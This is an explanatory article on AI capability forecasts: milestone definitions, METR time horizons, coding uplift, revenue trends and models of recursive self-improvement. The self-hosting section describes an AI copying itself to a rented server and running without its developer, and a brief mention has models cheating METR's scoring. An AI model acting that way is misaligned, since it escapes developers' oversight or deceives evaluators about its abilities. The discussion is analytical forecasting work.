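# Timelines for AI Self-Improvement, Self-Hosting and Other Capability Milestones

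## The milestones and what it means to date them

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability or independence. They come from academic surveys, forecasting websites, AI companies and individual researchers. Some give a date for a single event, most often the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything. Others, called staged timelines, give a date or a duration for each of several successive milestones. In a typical one, AI takes over programming at AI companies, then the rest of their research, then most other intellectual work.

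Two forecasters may name different years simply because they have different events in mind. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that builds mathematical forecasts of AI, cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics about much the same achievement in two ways. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Several of the milestone names below are AI Futures Project's own.

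### The inputs to AI progress

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations that adjust it until it performs well on its data or tasks. Progress depends on computing power ("compute"), data, and the work of finding better methods, which is done by people and increasingly by AI systems. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that show which methods work, so a company with a lot of research labour but few chips soon has more ideas than it can test.

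Forecasters often put hardware and software gains on one scale, effective compute. An algorithm that reaches the same score with a third of the calculation has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The report rounds the product, 11.25, down to tenfold growth a year and warns that each factor is uncertain. Data fits this scheme less well. The AI Futures Project gives data no separate term in its model and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which may be too optimistic if good data runs short.

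To measure AI models' abilities rather than the inputs used to build them, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because it stops being useful once the best models score near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. Where several AI models have taken the same tests, a statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that success on harder tests counts for more.

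The index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and ten points should represent the same gain anywhere on the scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with a score of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index has the same flaws as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a model that excels in only one area may score low.

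Most staged timelines define their milestones in terms of work and who is needed to do it, because a company can't tell from an ECI score of 174 whether it could do without its programmers.

### From reasoning to research

Advanced reasoning is the most loosely defined milestone. It usually means expert-level performance on hard problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics, but there is no agreed threshold. By many definitions, AI has already reached it. As examples, Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated in one batch.

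Research requires more than coding. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, describes AI agents completing what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on software engineering (SWE) projects. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised heavily, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The agents were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of choosing the right experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. This gap is why people often split AI R&D, the research and engineering that improves AI systems, into a coding milestone and a research milestone.

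The coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its arrival as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model defines an AC more exactly as a system that, if dropped into the present day and given 5% of the company's compute, would be as productive alone as the company's human coders working without AI. Because the comparison is with coders who lack AI, engineers who have it might still be worth their salaries when the milestone arrives.

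A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In the model, a SAR must qualify as an AC and also, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work, not just the kinds done at an AI company. AI Futures Project's test is whether the AI, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. The essay from Redwood Research argues that this test may be weaker than AI Futures Project intended, and adds a requirement that the AI beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that can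 be done remotely. Some timelines also include artificial superintelligence (ASI), which AI Futures Project places twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems speed up the next round, so it has no natural date. A weak form is already under way. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found that AI is an integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. Forecasters dispute whether the rounds get shorter. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical system does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to make growth level off in an S-curve long before then, though nobody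 knows at what level of ability. Anyone who dates the start of recursive self-improvement therefore has to specify how strong the loop must be to count.

### Running without a developer, and without anyone

"Self-hosting" has two meanings in computing. A self-hosting compiler can build new versions of itself from its own source code. A self-hosted website or service runs on its owner's machines instead of a provider's. The milestone uses the second meaning and refers to an AI system that keeps itself running on computing power it obtains and maintains without its developer. Designing and training a successor may seem closer to what the compiler does, but it counts as automated AI research. Either milestone could come without the other. For example, an AI might copy itself to a rented server and pay the bills without being able to do research. Researchers already test for parts of self-hosting,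 such as self-replication.

Even so, that AI would depend on the people who keep the server's power on and manufacture its replacement chips. Self-sufficiency is a stronger condition, in which AI systems could also maintain and expand the physical industry they depend on. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep growing its own population after every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. AI that could in principle run a chip factory is not self-sufficient until somebody has built the necessary robots and connected it to them.

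### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra distinguishes several milestones that people speak of as the single moment when "AI does AI research." The test for each is how far output falls when the humans are removed.

In every major sector of the economy, removing all the people would always have cut output by 100%. Without tractors and harvesters, a farm's yields would probably drop by well over 90%, but without farmers the machines would stand still and produce nothing. The two losses need not add up to 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

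Cotra marks three thresholds on the way from there to full independence. AI reaches adequacy when it could make some progress without people, however slowly and wastefully. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess AI has already reached supremacy if the goal is the most wins per dollar, since a human partner only adds cost.

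The invented figures below show how the test works for an AI company. Progress with people and AI together is 100 in every row.

| Progress without the people | Progress without the AI | Threshold passed |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 70 | None |
| 2 | 50 | Adequacy |
| 25 | 20 | Parity |
| 80 | 5 | Cotra's earlier "full automation": a loss of less than 25% |
| 105 | 1 | Supremacy |

In the second row, AI can do AI research without humans, but no sensible company would have it do so. In the third, the AI matters more than the staff, but the company would still lose three quarters of its progress if it dismissed them. A forecaster could honestly describe any row from the second down as "automated AI research", and those rows might be years apart. The AC is in effect the parity test applied to coding alone, which helps explain why forecasters can expect it before parity in AI research as a whole.

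Some thresholds will also be hard to detect. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI agents left alone at an AI company would probably get stuck and research would halt within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Nobody runs the experiment, because a company gains nothing by handing its research to AI that can barely do it. Parity is also hard to date because it depends on the comparison chosen. Redwood Research compares losing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020, which is slightly different from having no AI.

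Cotra applies the three thresholds to two domains, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, the factories that make them, the suppliers of those factories' equipment, and power plants. She thinks these two domains will set the pace for all others. She expects AI research to reach the thresholds first, with a couple of years between adequacy and parity and at most one more year to supremacy. The last step would be short because parity would in effect increase the number of researchers from thousands to millions. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. After that, automating production would mainly require building enough machines for the AI to control. Redwood Research reports her median dates as early 2030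 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity.

Production adequacy is close to bare self-sufficiency. Production supremacy is well beyond that, and Cotra thinks reaching it would mean that people could no longer contribute anything to any physical goal whose achievement an outsider could verify. The step from research to production is the more speculative half of the scheme, because it depends on how quickly AI that is good at software can master physical industry and how quickly anyone can build the hardware.

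### How to read a forecast

Once the event is defined, a forecast is a probability distribution over future years. For example, a forecaster might hold the following view of a milestone (the numbers are again invented).

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 15% | 47% |
| 2030 | 12% | 59% |
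| 2031–2035 | 21% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The forecast's most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, while its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is in early 2030. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 68%.

The gap arises because the distribution has a long right tail. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but many things could delay it for decades, such as a collapse in investment or a missing ability that nobody knows how to supply.

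According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent and others misreported how far the group's views had moved since it published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They compared the year the group had earlier considered most likely with a date from its newer model. The model produced that date with every parameter set to its median value, and the result can differ significantly from the median of many simulated runs with varying parameters. A model's output can also differ from its makers' opinion, because they often adjust it for whatever they think the model leaves out.

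Long tails also mean that a reader cannot find the expected wait between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. Suppose two independent delays each have a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting ten. The median of each is one year, but the median of their total is eleven, because the chance that both are short is only 36%. In the Redwood Research forecasts, the median dates for AI research parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but the median wait between them, provided parity comes before 2035, is about one and three quarter years.

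Finally, many published dates are conditional. In its summer 2026 update, AI Futures Project said its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, and some forecasters had assumed something different from what the documentation implied. Redwood Research's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive policies to slow AI but include ordinary regulatory obstacles, so the two sets of dates are not quite comparable. A forecast of what will happen would also have to allow for deliberate delay, so its dates would normally be later. If a government halted large training runs, the AI Futures Project dates would be neither right nor wrong, because their condition would no longer hold.

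## Forecasts that extend measured trends

The simplest way to forecast when a milestone will be reached is to find a quantity that has grown steadily, assume it will keep growing, and calculate when it will reach the level that corresponds to the milestone. Forecasters of automated AI research have mostly extended three quantities: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the speedup AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. In each case they can measure the present level and the growth rate, at least roughly, but they have to guess the target level.

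### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of these trends is in models' time horizons, which METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The tasks take from a few seconds to many hours, and a computer can score them. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. It estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable human times.

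Next, each AI model attempts each task six times, with software tools to work with. Staff check the runs for cheating, in which the AI exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve for each model that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the value of t at which p is 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/b).

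Benjamin Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. Those two points imply that b is about 0.53, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about 30%. If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about eight seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

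A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

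### From seven months to under four

METR first published the trend in March 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 a year, from two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date.

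METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the set of tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
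| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is weaker confirmation than it appears, since METR reused its old scores for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the change comes mainly from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are used, and a forecast that extends it for several years includes any distortion those tasks introduced.

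*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It suggested that companies had got a temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained on its successes. Once this training took up a large share of their computing power, they could no longer scale it up as quickly.

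The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

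A forecast from the start of 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The outcome, about a 40-hour working week, was near the top of her range and much closer to the faster trend. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is only approximate.

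### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Unlike an ordinary benchmark, METR's measure has no maximum score, but it too stops working well when models become too good for its tasks. If a model succeeds on many of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops below half. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, after a correction, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

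Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. The times for the rest were estimates. The longest task took about 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt it. The additions in November therefore rely on estimates of how long people would take, and the figure of a working week depends on how accurate those estimates are.

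Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be biased if stronger programmers did the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then take an ordinary expert longer than the recorded times suggest. Testing this would need data that METR has not released.

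The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, the best models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, so the uneven scale may account for part of the acceleration that METR measured in those years. It would not explain the later growth from five hours to a week.

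### Extending coding uplift

Until 2026, the AI Futures Project used METR's trend to forecast when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's trend "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In August 2026 the group wrote that the method had huge weaknesses and gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

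An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus one. AI Futures Project assumes that this part grows exponentially. If the uplift is U now, the doubling time is d and the AC corresponds to an uplift of A, the wait is:

d × log2((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the AC. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so starting from August 2026 the forecast date is May 2028.

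The inputs are rough. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the present uplift was about 1.04x. It came from a METR study of developers' productivity, which found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x and probably underestimated the effect. At the high end, Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7x for all AI R&D labour, though AI presumably speeds up coding more than the rest of that work.

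The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. However, the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Adjusting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.6 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further to 5, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

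The table applies the formula to some of the other values, counting from August 2026 each time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
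| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full mathematical model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters far more. Starting speedups of 1.04x and 1.2x give dates almost a year apart, because uplift minus one is five times larger in the second case, even though both speedups might feel like "a bit faster" to an engineer.

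### Revenue as a third anchor

The group also extends the trend in the leading AI developer's revenue. It fits an exponential curve relating annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group then guesses the leading company's revenue when it reaches the AC and uses the curve to find the corresponding capability level. Because the curve ties revenue to capability rather than to dates, the forecast can change if progress speeds up or if companies build data centres more slowly.

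Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five to seven times a year. At those rates, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten about the revenue of a company with an AC would miss the date by the same amount of time.

Todd calls revenue a favourite benchmark because customers have to pay, which makes it hard to inflate. Yet it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to ability, such as profit margins or how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Combined revenue can also mislead when the mix of companies changes. In Todd's figures, revenue across the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a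 year and Anthropic tenfold, so most of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, even with neither company's growth rate rising much. The group avoids this problem by following only the leading developer, although the leader can change.

### Which horizon, and how fast

AI Futures Project says it does not know what time horizon corresponds to the AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will stay exponential. The table below starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows when AI would reach three candidate thresholds under three assumptions about growth. A working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

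| Horizon that counts as automation | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | First doubling 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | January 2028 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| One year | Early 2030 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| Ten years | Early 2032 | July 2029 | September 2028 |

The dates span almost five years, and METR's measurements do not show which is right. In the last column, the doubling times add up to at most 36 months, however many doublings there are, so AI would pass every threshold by November 2029.

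The usual argument for such faster-than-exponential growth is that long tasks call for general skills, so an AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough to work for several weeks should need little more to work for several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people do not develop this way. A junior programmer who can handle tasks of a few weeks is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project over several years. The reply has some merit, because long projects need skills that short ones hardly test. But AI companies can train models on those skills too, so growth could still be faster than exponential.

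Attempts to connect horizons with effects on research have also been unreliable. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of R&D inside AI companies. Cotra judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were already improving twice as fast in October 2026, mostly because of AI. The best public models then had horizons of about a week. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons, but probably not 25 times longer.

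Forecasting from uplift avoids part of this problem because the target is a speedup rather than a task length. The group also expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but this affects the date much less because about four doublings remain.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, unlike most jobs. Employees draw on earlier conversations and code they already know, and their colleagues may disagree about whether their work is good. METR agrees that this limits what a horizon means. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an expert on the project might be much quicker. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *How to game the METR plot* adds that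 the original collection had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between METR horizons and agents' performance on actual work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates METR horizons from models' ECI scores and compares them with results from work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He also argues that the gap is widening, because this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

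EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that make the growth look better than that. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. The October rate for the longer tasks is higher than the March rate for tasks half as long, so at that level of success the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. A forecast of the AC has to allow for both, because a company that dismissed its engineers would need agents it could depend on.

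Some of the difference in level may come from how it is measured. An agent that needs one small correction does not count as finishing without help, and some of the tasks people give it may be impossible. Naam acknowledges this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead of the other two.

METR's November update tried to measure judgment directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs clearly useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models may keep improving faster at coding and mathematics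 than at choosing research directions. This matters less for the AC than for a fully automated researcher, though software engineers also have to decide what is worth building.

### Taking engineers' word for it

Coding uplift is meant to measure how much faster engineers get all their work done, including the messy parts. But the estimates rely heavily on engineers' own reports, which tend to be too high. Todd points to a METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up, and thinks the true gain behind Anthropic's 4x figure was closer to Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6x.

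The forecasters reply that exaggeration affects the level of reported uplift more than its trend. If engineers always report four times the true gain, uplift minus one still doubles at the same rate, and the AC arrives two doublings, or ten months, later. This reply works if the exaggeration was constant, but the surveys are poor evidence that it was. The 1.25x figure was the median among about 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x figure was a geometric mean from a later survey. Enthusiasm for a striking new model could also have raised the second figure more than the first.

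Reported speedups had risen again by November 2026, when Cotra writes that Anthropic staff informally put theirs from internal models at about 12x. A rise from 4x in April to 12x in November implies that uplift minus one doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly the doubling time that Kokotajlo calculated and then lengthened. If the 12x figure applied to coding, a doubling time of 5 months would put the AC in March 2027. Cotra separately considers roughly 10x plausible because research also needs computing power, so AI has to speed up researchers' labour by far more than 2x to double the pace of progress. This estimate is very uncertain, as she says, and it covers research labour as a whole, not only coding.

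AI Futures Project drew some confidence from getting similar dates for the AC from time horizons, uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose the inputs, and all three methods use the same model of how quickly effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift every date in the same direction. The group concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and that Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own values for it.

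The forecasters adjust the dates they get from extending the trends. Lifland adds time for mistakes in the model and for a possible shortage of good training data. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the AC. He chose 2030 and still thinks that was the better estimate. A third member of the group put the chance of an AC by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%. Kokotajlo, by contrast, moved his date one month earlier, because events had been moving at about three quarters of the speed in *AI 2027*. The group revised its forecasts again in November 2026, after new measurements from inside AI companies.

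## Mathematical models of automated AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will keep growing at a similar rate. AI that does research could break that assumption, because better AI would make AI improve faster. Researchers use mathematical models to estimate how large this effect could be. The simplest model has one unknown number, while the model behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts has 33 parameters.

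### A loop with one parameter

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

S = E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling total effort doubles S. If r is 0.5, doubling S takes four times the effort, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

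While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, a doubling of S also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = kS

Two effects now compete. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous one, but twice as many researchers share the work. Each doubling therefore takes

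2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doublings get shorter and shorter. If r is exactly 1, growth is a steady exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes two months (an invented figure).

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
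|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 29 months | 8.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 days | 7 months |

Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 18 months, so it must stop applying before then. Early growth depends less on r than the table might suggest. Even with r at 0.7, S would grow about fourteenfold in the first year, because the first doubling takes so little time.

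### Estimating r

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers grew. They concluded that software had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all AI R&D could produce dramatically better AI within months, without new chips.

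In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get an r of 1, exactly on the boundary. They assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year while research effort triples. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress at the largest scales, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort still triples, those imply an r between 0.83 and 2.1.

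The estimate of r also depends on how effort is measured. Eth and Davidson used the number of researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. Some of the progress was due to that extra compute, so an r calculated from headcount alone is probably too high for a future in which the number of chips stays fixed.

### When AI does only part of the research

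The one-parameter model assumes full automation, which has not happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. The condition is met if r multiplied by two other numbers exceeds 1. The first is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The second is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 for a tenfold gain.

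With r at 1, each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and gave engineers little or no measurable speedup. They spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers had reported over the 16 points and got 9% per point, well short of the required 15%.

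This result is sensitive to the assumptions and data behind it, though. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required figure drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The average also includes early points at which AI barely helped, which would obscure any recent rise. However, the fourfold uplift is probably exaggerated, and it describes engineers' work, which is only one part of research. The data don't show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

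### Running short of compute

Suppose a research project needs 50 days of thinking and coding and 50 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5 days instead of 100, and it would still take 50 days if the thinking and coding were instant.

Real researchers with plenty of labour and few chips would adapt, for example by running smaller experiments, planning each one more carefully and stopping unpromising ones sooner. How much this helps depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour grows and compute does not, with the two inputs weighted equally.

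| Increase in labour | Fixed waiting time, as in the example | Substitution as in the AI Futures Model | Cobb–Douglas |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.9x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 6.8x | 10x |
| 10,000x | 2.0x | 23x | 100x |

In the last column, output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard form in economics in which more labour always helps. The middle column uses the AI Futures Project's median guess about substitution, as reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The three assumptions give fairly similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, but the results differ by a factor of 50 for a ten-thousandfold increase, so we can infer little from present-day experience about what would happen after full automation.

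There is little evidence on which column is closest. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate substitution between labour and compute from changes in their relative prices, and call its findings inconclusive. An AI company could find out by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams get, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper survey, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

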